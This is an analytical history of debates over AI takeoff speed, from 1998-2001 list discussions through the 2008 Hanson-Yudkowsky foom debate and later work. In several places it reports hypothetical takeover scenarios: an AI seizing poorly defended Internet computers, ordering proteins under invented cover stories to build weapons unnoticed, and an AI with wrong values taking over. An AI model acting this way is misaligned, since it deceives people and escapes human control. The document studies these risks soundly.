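Yudkowsky answered that an AI spread across the Internet could choose jobs that suited slow communication. It could send out many independent pieces of work and collect the results a second, a minute or an hour later. It could then have "large but very slow thoughts", or a huge number of small, fast ones, although its largest fast thought would be no larger than before. He described the constraint with a ratio, S, which is the time a signal takes to travel between two parts of a mind divided by the time one part needs for a single step. In a brain, S is about 1. For 1 GHz processors whose messages take a tenth of a second to cross the Internet, S is 100 million. Yudkowsky accepted numbers of this kind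 but said they did not show how much worse the thinking would be.

Rogers was unpersuaded. He assumed that an AI could not tolerate errors or crashes, and argued that this left very little room to expand it across loosely connected computers. In his view, a task that took a local cluster a day might take years over the Internet, and a seed AI running there might never reach critical mass. Yudkowsky replied that Rogers was picturing an AI as one big algorithm, when a real AI would be a system of many. The AI could rewrite the components that didn't suit the Internet and keep the rest on a fast local machine. Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel had said much the same.

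Rogers was right about the kind of hardware that mattered. Companies train the largest language models in data centres with very fast links between the chips, not on borrowed home computers. Yudkowsky's idea of splitting up the work has also held up. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained language models on separate groups of machines that combined their results only once every few hundred steps, with little loss in quality. People worked out that method, so an AI good at programming presumably could too, but the method doesn't turn the whole Internet into a supercomputer.

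### Which comes first, the hardware or the skill to use it

Hal Finney thought nobody yet knew whether a human-level AI could run on something like the Internet. He raised a different problem, that the AI might need the Internet's computers to become superhuman but be unable to use them until it was superhuman. He suggested that an "idiot savant" that was brilliant at programming and poor at everything else might get around this, because the AI needed to be superhuman only at designing software.

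Yudkowsky conceded that if the AI was stuck in this way, there would be no singularity until somebody could buy a big enough supercomputer. He thought this unlikely because he expected software to be the main constraint. If progress was smooth, he argued, the AI would first be able to take off using the whole Internet. A month or two later it could take off on the fastest supercomputer, and after another month or two on whatever machine its programmers had used.

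These intervals require very fast progress. The fastest supercomputer of 2001, IBM's ASCI White, performed roughly 10¹³ operations a second. Even the small part of the Internet that Bradbury considered, equal to one brain, was a thousand times as powerful. To move from the Internet to the supercomputer in two months, the AI and its programmers would have to cut its hardware needs a thousandfold. If Rogers was right that most of the Internet's power is useless to an AI, the cut could be somewhat smaller. Otherwise the AI would already have to be improving its own code very rapidly, and whether it could do so was the point in dispute.

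Yudkowsky also told Finney that any AI good enough for a slow singularity would be more than good enough for a hard takeoff. This is why he saw no stage between an AI that runs without much effect and superintelligence. Large language models aren't seed AIs, but they are a problem for that view, since they have already changed the way many people work and study without a hard takeoff.

### What speed meant for safety

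Samantha Atkins wrote on 28 May that the fast path assumed a lot of "friggin magic". Somebody would have to build a true AI and then a superintelligence, and make sure it was wise and Friendly, the Singularity Institute's word for an AI that is reliably good to people. She said a miscalculation would be completely catastrophic. She thought gradual enhancement might be the only way for people to become more than human without massive destruction and terror, and perhaps the best way to keep human qualities such as compassion.

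Yudkowsky replied that the fast path meant only that an AI above a certain threshold would reach superintelligence fairly soon. He called the slow path, in which an AI would reach the human level and stay there for fifty years, "screamingly anthropomorphic". He saw no connection with Friendliness.

This was a poor description of the slow path. Goertzel expected something like an AI that kept improving and became vastly superhuman over ten years, and such an AI would not have stalled at any point. Yudkowsky was right that speed by itself doesn't determine an AI's goals, but it does affect how long people have to notice that they gave it the wrong ones. In a two-week takeoff, they would need to get the goals right beforehand, whereas over ten years they might find a mistake while they could still correct it.

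In his August message to Hixson, Yudkowsky himself described a case where speed mattered. He imagined a trillion programs evolving on a computer the size of the Moon. They might go from stupid to superintelligent so suddenly that they missed the long period of social life in which human altruism developed. He was writing about evolution rather than a carefully designed seed AI, but the example connected speed to altruism, a connection he hadn't seen in May.

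Samantha Atkins answered that humankind would probably be better off if the full singularity did not arrive within a decade or two. She didn't believe anyone could make a seed AI that "flashes to superintelligence" and turns out both Friendly and wise in the time Yudkowsky had in mind. She would be happy to be wrong, but even then she doubted most people would welcome the "SysOp", Yudkowsky's idea of a superintelligence that would look after everybody as a kind of operating system for the world.

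Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, replied that 150,000 people were dying every day and told her to multiply that by ten years, which gives about 550 million deaths. This is a serious argument, but it supports haste only if haste adds little risk. The deaths would equal roughly 9 per cent of the world's population of about six billion. Counting only people then alive, a ten-year delay would therefore save lives overall if it reduced the chance of killing everybody by more than about nine percentage points. Neither of them estimated that chance. Atkins was also answering a wish for a later singularity, which is a separate issue from the speed of a takeoff, since a takeoff could start later and still last only two weeks.

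Eugen Leitl expected a fast takeoff and thought this was a reason not to build the AI. In the autumn of 2000 he argued on Extropians for temporarily giving up work on AI, and suggested that "Turing Police" should perhaps enforce this. He didn't expect the threat to become relevant for two or three decades. He asked Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky to reconsider whether they would get what they were trying to build, especially if they used evolutionary algorithms. Atkins answered on 2 October that the Institute had no plans to use them at that point and was the least of Leitl's worries. As evidence he forwarded the message Goertzel had sent to SL4 the night before.

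By the following April Leitl was arguing that an AI was too complex for people to write, and that decades of failure by thousands of teams had shown this. He thought people might succeed by defining what they wanted and letting a system work out how to achieve it. Once such a system was well into designing itself, he argued, it would not need "slow and stupid" human guardians, and it would be "literally the end of the world". His view of human programmers resembles More's, but he disagreed with More about what would follow.

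Goertzel worried less about the AIs than about bad people using them. He argued that Webminds would not have evolved among predators, and that their makers could program them to be happier when others were happy. But he recognized that one selfish Webmind in a kind community could "make itself king". A central authority couldn't prevent this because nobody owns the Internet, so the kind ones would have to refuse to deal with it, even when refusing left them worse off. This solution depends on a slow takeoff, although he didn't put it that way. Refusing to deal with a Webmind hurts it only while it needs the others, and after a two-week takeoff it might not need them.

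### Planning for something slower

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, last modified in April 2001, kept its older strategies as a valid fallback if seed AI turned out "less tractable than expected". This covered a seed AI that was difficult to build, but not one that worked and then improved slowly. By his reasoning, there was little need to plan for slow improvement.

Michael Butler suggested in July that intelligence might have an unknown limit, comparable to the speed of light, that would bend its growth curve into an S, though he was "not proposing, just considering" the idea. An S-shaped curve can still be extremely steep in the middle, so such a limit would rule out a hard takeoff only if it were not far above the human level.

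On 27 December, Jones (2001) wrote in *how shall the singularity take off?* that he had been thinking for over a week about a phrase of Yudkowsky's, something like "those in denial of the hard-takeoff model". He suggested that people look for alternatives and, if possible, write equations for them. The equations might include a term that nobody knew about because it had been zero at every rate of growth in history. Jones proposed opposition from machines as that term. While a friendly AI was developing its successor, a lesser AI, misguided rather than malicious, might try to stop or reverse the process. He noted that some humans openly wanted to reverse the advance of knowledge and destroy what others had made, probably thinking of the attacks of 11 September. He argued that an AI with the same aim could do far more to achieve it, and that the result might be a soft takeoff or a series of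 failed ones.

Jones's idea is more specific than Benford's "resistive term", but it requires an opponent strong enough to slow the leading AI. If the leading AI becomes vastly superhuman in a couple of weeks, a lesser AI has very little time to interfere. The opposition could slow a takeoff that was already fairly slow, or one in which the lesser AI was part of the same system and could interfere from the beginning.

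## How the early objections compare with the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff speed again in 2008, when both were writing for the blog Overcoming Bias. They exchanged two posts in June, and the main debate ran from 12 November into December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects 55 posts, including two by Carl Shulman and one by the economist James Miller. "Foom" was the nickname for a sudden intelligence explosion inside a single project.

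Yudkowsky defended the possibility of a foom. Hanson expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy, with no project far ahead of the rest. In "Setting the Stage", Hanson wrote that both of them thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Near the end of the debate, Hanson guessed that such an AI would have to double its capability about 60 times in roughly a week, or about once every three hours.

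### The objections ten years later

Early in the debate, Hanson asked for the best presentation of the case for a hard takeoff, because earlier ones seemed "pretty hand-wavy" compared with economists' analyses of growth. He had made much the same complaint in September 1998. When Yudkowsky didn't supply a summary, Hanson wrote one himself in "AI Go Foom". (The book dates this post 10 November, but the post quotes another from the 18th.) In Hanson's summary, a machine can rewrite all its code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. The machine therefore improves faster than people do, and faster still as it gets smarter. If its advantage is large enough, it could go from below human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days.

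Yudkowsky instead described his argument as an attempt to fit curves to the history of evolution and invention, then ask what happens when improvements feed directly back into whatever produces them. He expected progress to be flat below some threshold and explosive above it, much like the "sharp snaps and bottlenecks" he had predicted in 1998.

The table compares five of the early objections with their 2008 versions. Yudkowsky did not answer every critic directly in 1998, so in some rows the third column gives his general position.

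| Objection and who raised it | Form in 2008 | Yudkowsky in 1998 | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Had his reply changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements get harder (Hanson) | Even a society of uploads uses up its easy wins | Each jump in intelligence brings a new list of ideas | Evolution reached the human brain without slowing down | Yes, he had new evidence |
| Progress needs many small insights (Hanson) | Content matters more than architecture | A few big wins explain most of AI | Stored facts do nothing without the right algorithms | Little |
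| Past growth rates are a guide (Hanson) | Four growth modes suggest the next one | No past growth is comparable | Trends fail when their causes change, but the origin of life is a partial precedent | Partly |
| The physical world and the economy cause delays (More, Benford) | Factories depend on the rest of the economy | Drexler's nanotechnology removes most delays | An AI could order proteins by mail | Yes, it was more specific |
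| Technology spreads between projects (Sandberg) | Leaks keep leads small | An AI that leads in one field can take care of the others | AI progress comes in cliffs or is hard to share | Partly, he had a fuller account |

### Whether brains had become harder to improve

Yudkowsky's reply changed most on the difficulty of improvement. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", he argued from human evolution that the search for better brain designs had not run into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. Selection pressure on our ancestors' brains had been roughly constant, and getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* had not taken ten times as long as getting from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is also only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size.

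This is better evidence than anything he offered in 1998, because it concerns the design of minds. However, it depends on selection for better brains having been constant, and Yudkowsky himself allowed that it may have grown stronger over the last few million years. If it did, brains could have improved steadily even as each improvement became harder to find. The fossils also can't show how the difficulty of finding improvements rises beyond the human level, where most of a foom would happen.

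Hanson had also changed his position. In 1998 he doubted that any undiscovered improvement would make AI programs ten times as productive. In "Emulations Go Foom" he expected that once people could run a human brain on a computer, they would easily find "several orders of magnitude" of efficiency gains before further gains became hard. He thought the first uploads would copy the brain in unnecessary detail, which could then be removed. This is close to Yudkowsky's 1998 argument that a crude first seed AI could become a hundred times as efficient. But Yudkowsky now doubted that anybody could cut so much from a copied brain without understanding how it worked.

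Yudkowsky also argued that a soft takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". He compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year has paid $30 after three years if the owner spends the interest, but the money grows exponentially if the owner reinvests it. Reinvesting changes the equation from y = m × t to dy/dt = m × y. He expected that feeding the output of the long chain of processes behind intelligence back into its start would make improvement either fade out or accelerate explosively.

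But his bond grows smoothly at any interest rate, with nothing finely adjusted. Shulman's model of upload research doesn't need fine adjustment either. In it, ds/dt = h × e, where s is the research already done, h is the project's hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. If e is proportional to s, research doubles steadily with any fixed amount of hardware, and ten times the hardware only makes it double ten times as fast. A relation slightly off proportional would give nearly the same growth for many doublings, as exponents close to 1 do in Moravec's equations. Shulman thought that steady doubling would need a very specific relation between e and s, and a different one for each value of h, but the range of relations that give nearly steady doubling is much wider than that.

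### What past growth could predict

In 1998 Hanson offered Yudkowsky ten kinds of growth for comparison, and Yudkowsky rejected all of them. By 2008 Hanson had narrowed his list to four jumps in the growth rate: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about ten thousand and industry about two hundred. From these he predicted that the next jump would bring a doubling time of a week to a month.

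In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky answered that a trend is a poor guide once its causes change. Human engineers had produced Moore's law, he argued, so replacing them with minds that think a million times faster should speed up progress, though he didn't claim to know by how much. Hanson was less confident in his trend than this exchange suggests. He put the chance that it wouldn't continue at between a quarter and a half.

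Yudkowsky no longer rejected every comparison, though. He looked for precedents in the first molecule that copied itself and in the human brain, each of which began a new and faster kind of search for good designs. In "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", Hanson tried to use this history to test whether changes to the process of improvement matter most. If they do, the largest speedups should coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with innovations such as cells, sex, writing and science. He compared this prediction with five dramatic events in the fossil record, between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them fit the second group, and none fit the first. Writing also appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming.

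Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his theory. A new kind of wolf might burn 10 per cent more energy to hunt 20 per cent better, and if prey is limited, there will be fewer wolves, so counting wolves doesn't measure how fast evolution is improving them. That is a fair objection, but he didn't offer a better test. When Hanson said he hoped there was some data the theory could connect to, Yudkowsky answered that this depended on how much he wanted to predict. In 1998 they had disagreed in the same way over whether economic growth was a suitable measure.

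### Content and architecture

Of the early disputes, the 1998 one over Lenat's programs most closely resembles the 2008 debate. In 1998 Hanson argued that AI needed a great many small pieces of knowledge, while Yudkowsky argued that it needed a few large ideas. In 2008 they called this a question of content versus architecture, meaning what a mind knows versus how it is built.

Hanson's new example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build still better ones. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson compared Engelbart's project to "UberTool", an imaginary company that keeps its tools to itself and improves them until it can take over most industries. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost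 anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped much, because tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. He had a good reason, since Engelbart's tools helped with only part of his team's work, and the brains that did the rest stayed the same. Still, Engelbart had a largely correct plan and did not pull ahead, which is a useful warning to anyone who expects the first people with the right plan to do so.

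Hanson also defended Lenat in "I Heart Cyc", and took from him the view that researchers overrate architecture. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky wrote that Cyc wouldn't worry him even with a Moon-sized computer to run on. He thought people underestimated the brain's algorithms because introspection doesn't reveal them. In his view, a store of facts without such algorithms could only play back human words, like a tape recorder, however much anyone spent on filling it.

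Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had changed his mind about Cyc, and they were still partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky was criticizing the use of facts that people had typed in as symbols. Hanson's point also applies to knowledge that a program learns on its own, since even a perfectly designed mind that knows nothing has a lot to learn.

### From the spread of technology to "local or global"

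In 1998 it was mainly Sandberg who discussed the spread of technology, while Hanson focused mostly on the growth rate. By 2008 the spread of technology was central to Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky. In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed about fifteen factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Competitors stay close together when information leaks, when they share standards and when they need one another's products. The gap widens if early wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices.

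Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own. One was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought this explained why human brains, but not Engelbart, had taken over the world. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea.

Hanson explained the size of past leads by how hard the leader was to copy. Other animals could not copy human inventions, so humans left them far behind. Farmers and industrialists could copy one another, so their leads were much smaller. He expected ideas about machine minds to spread between projects too, which seems likely where the projects use similar methods. If they have built very different kinds of mind, an improvement to one may be useless to the others. Yudkowsky had added differences in structure to the list largely for this reason.

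In a comment on "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky set out three possibilities. Progress might be so smooth that no project gets far ahead even if all of them keep secrets. It might be steep enough that a project can dominate by keeping secrets, but not if all projects share. Or it might contain cliffs, so that even if all projects share everything, one of them could make a last discovery and be able to take over. He placed nanotechnology in the second case and AI in the third. Sandberg had addressed a similar question in 1998, when he argued that an owner needs a large enough lead to stop everyone else. But Yudkowsky still had to show that AI had cliffs, and for this he relied mostly on his argument about self-improvement.

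Hanson worried that people who describe a technology as winner-take-all might help to make it so, because a total war exists once any substantial group believes it does. Vinge had imagined nearly the same thing in his story of two states racing to build a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky objected that he had never used a phrase as inflammatory as "total tech war", and that he thought the technology was winner-take-all whatever people called it.

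The earlier objection about friction returned in 2008 as a dispute about manufacturing. In "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, Hanson argued that futurists imagine colonies, factories and AI projects as self-sufficient, like small tribes, when real ones depend on the whole world. He added in "Whither Manufacturing?" that even fully automated production might not be local, and that an AI which depended on distant suppliers would find it harder to build weapons unnoticed. Yudkowsky returned to his 2001 idea of an AI that orders proteins to build nanotechnology, and added that it would invent cover stories for its orders. Hanson answered that taking over the world might take more than a few mail-order proteins. In 1998 Yudkowsky had only deferred to Drexler, and he now had a specific route, but nobody had shown that an AI could get from the proteins to an industry.

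### Uploads, optimisation and wrong values

In September 1998 Hanson complained when people answered a question about Vinge with their own scenarios, including uploads. In 2008 he brought up uploads himself, as the route to machine intelligence he thought most likely to succeed first. He had written about them since 1994. They suited his argument because copying a mind doesn't require understanding how it works, so the first upload need not depend on a brilliant idea that only one project has.

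He expected investors to ignore a trillion-dollar project with a 1 per cent chance of success, but thought dozens of groups would join the race once the price fell below a billion. He doubted that the winner could be much more than a year ahead. It would still need months or years to get regulatory approval and persuade people to accept uploads. The economy would then settle into a much faster growth rate.

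Shulman replied that uploads could also produce a single winner. A project could copy a few loyal experts millions of times, giving it a huge staff with the same aims. He thought a government would probably seize any company that was about to do this. Hanson said the comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them plausible. Miller, an economist, said yes. Shulman's point is a serious objection to Sandberg's earlier argument that a small group could not contain enough specialists, since a group that can copy people doesn't have to stay small.

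Yudkowsky was less interested in uploads, which he saw as people running on different material. His central idea in 2008 was optimisation, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Most random arrangements of a car's parts would not drive, so any process that reliably produces working cars has a lot of this ability. Natural selection has it too. He argued that, throughout history, the process doing the improving had hardly changed while its products grew more complex. Cats, for example, are far more complex than the cycle of mutation and reproduction that made them. He believed a self-improving AI would be the first case where the whole process was open to improvement.

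Yudkowsky's 2008 argument develops his 1998 contrast between "A" being optimised by "B" and "C" being optimised by "C", and makes clearer why he thought history was a poor guide. It leaves open Hanson's earlier question of whether abilities would grow faster than problems got harder. Hanson also pointed out that the power to change one's own design does not bring the wisdom to change it well.

The largest difference from 1998 was in what Yudkowsky expected a takeoff to bring. In 1998 he thought the singularity was good and wanted it to come soon. By 2001 his institute was already writing about how to make an AI friendly, and in autumn 2008 he wrote on the blog that his younger self had wrongly assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would do what was right. He now thought that most current AI projects would destroy the world if they succeeded. In the comment on "Total Tech Wars", he described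 an AI with the wrong values and a decisive lead that could gain 10 units by trading or 1,000 by taking over the universe. He made up the numbers and assumed a takeover would work.

So Hanson's doubts about speed mattered more in 2008. If he was wrong in 1998, people like Yudkowsky would get what they hoped for sooner than expected, but by 2008 the same mistake might mean that everybody died before anyone could correct it. Hanson accepted that some people should study the problem, but he argued that most fooms might be slow enough not to need such study, and that somebody had to explain why any particular one would be different.

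### What had faded by 2008

Hardly anyone in 2008 argued about whether the future after superintelligence was knowable, a question that had been a major source of Hanson's earlier frustration with Vinge. Yudkowsky mentioned Vinge's horizon only in passing, to say that a world of uploads wouldn't count as one. The word "singularity" had also become awkward. Hanson used it for all four of the past jumps in growth he identified, and Yudkowsky objected that this came close to assuming the conclusion. The book titles one of Yudkowsky's June posts "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", but the post's original web address contains "singularity".

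Yudkowsky had also dropped the claim of infinite growth. He wrote that he wasn't claiming progress would literally follow dy/dt = exp(y), Moravec's equation of 1999. He called a line from "Staring Into the Singularity" "horrifyingly naive" and kept only the idea behind it, that the future contains a feedback loop the past did not.

Some of the technical criticism from 2001 had little effect on Yudkowsky's argument in 2008. In "Hard Takeoff", he again imagined an AI taking over the poorly defended computers on the Internet. He allowed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, but he didn't discuss the slow connections between those computers, which had been James Rogers's main objection. He did mention that the AI might rent more computers instead, which would avoid much of that problem.

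### Influence or resemblance

Hanson and Yudkowsky had both taken part in the 1998 discussion, so it isn't surprising that they repeated themselves in 2008, but it is less clear whether they were drawing on that discussion or had come back to the same positions. They cite none of the September 1998 messages in the posts from "Fund UberTool?" to "Emulations Go Foom", in "Recursive Self-Improvement", or in most of "Hard Takeoff", though they do cite other old work. Hanson used his essays of 1994 and 1999, and he took his five fossil events from a manuscript dated 23 September 1998, a day before he answered Yudkowsky about fixed factors in growth.

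One remark suggests that Yudkowsky had forgotten at least part of the earlier exchange. He wrote that Hanson, at a recent meeting in Oxford, had proposed checking the predictions of Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves, and that this surprised him because he had "never thought of that at all". But Hanson had asked him ten years earlier which kinds of past growth were relevant.

The continuity is easier to trace for Hanson. He finished the first version of his paper on growth modes during the Vinge discussion, and he was still arguing from it in 2008. The link with Sandberg is weaker. Hanson was a research associate of the Oxford institute that published Sandberg and Bostrom's report on brain emulation in 2008, and he cited the report in the debate. But he cited his own posts to explain his views on leaks, and an economist could easily have reached those views without Sandberg's help.

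### Yudkowsky's 2013 paper and later statements

Hanson and Yudkowsky met again for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's introduction to the dispute, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson wrote afterwards that the key question was the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking. He and Yudkowsky had been arguing about this since the thread on Lenat's programs.

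In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky treated the return on reinvested intelligence as an open problem. He began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

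The output took two minutes to double only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late. If all of them had come out at once with the same k, it would have doubled about every tenth of a second. The example shows how much the speed of growth depends on the length of each round, which he had largely assumed in 1998.

Yudkowsky described three outcomes for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Results grow only as the logarithm of the effort. On a base-10 scale, a million units of work yield 6, and reinvesting those 6 adds less than three millionths to the result. Even millions of copies of a genius achieve little more than one, and life goes on mostly as before.
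- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system contributes much of the total. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed that he held it.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short rounds).** One system improves its own code, or buys or steals more computers, and doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. When those gains run out, it is clever enough to develop nanotechnology.

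He still defended the last of these, but wrote that nobody understood the possible designs for minds well enough to calculate an answer as Fermi had. He added that whether a hard takeoff would be good or bad depended on the AI's goals.

Hanson remained unconvinced and published another post on the subject in 2014. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple architecture had succeeded without using centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that success at one game was weak evidence of how many ideas a generally capable mind would need.

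In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI. He said people would know more about the problem later, money spent on it now could not go to anything else, and he had not heard a compelling reason to act early. Waiting makes sense if progress is slow enough for people to use what they learn. Yudkowsky's case came to depend less on speed. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argued mainly that nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI the goals its makers intend, which would be dangerous even if the AI took years to become superhuman.
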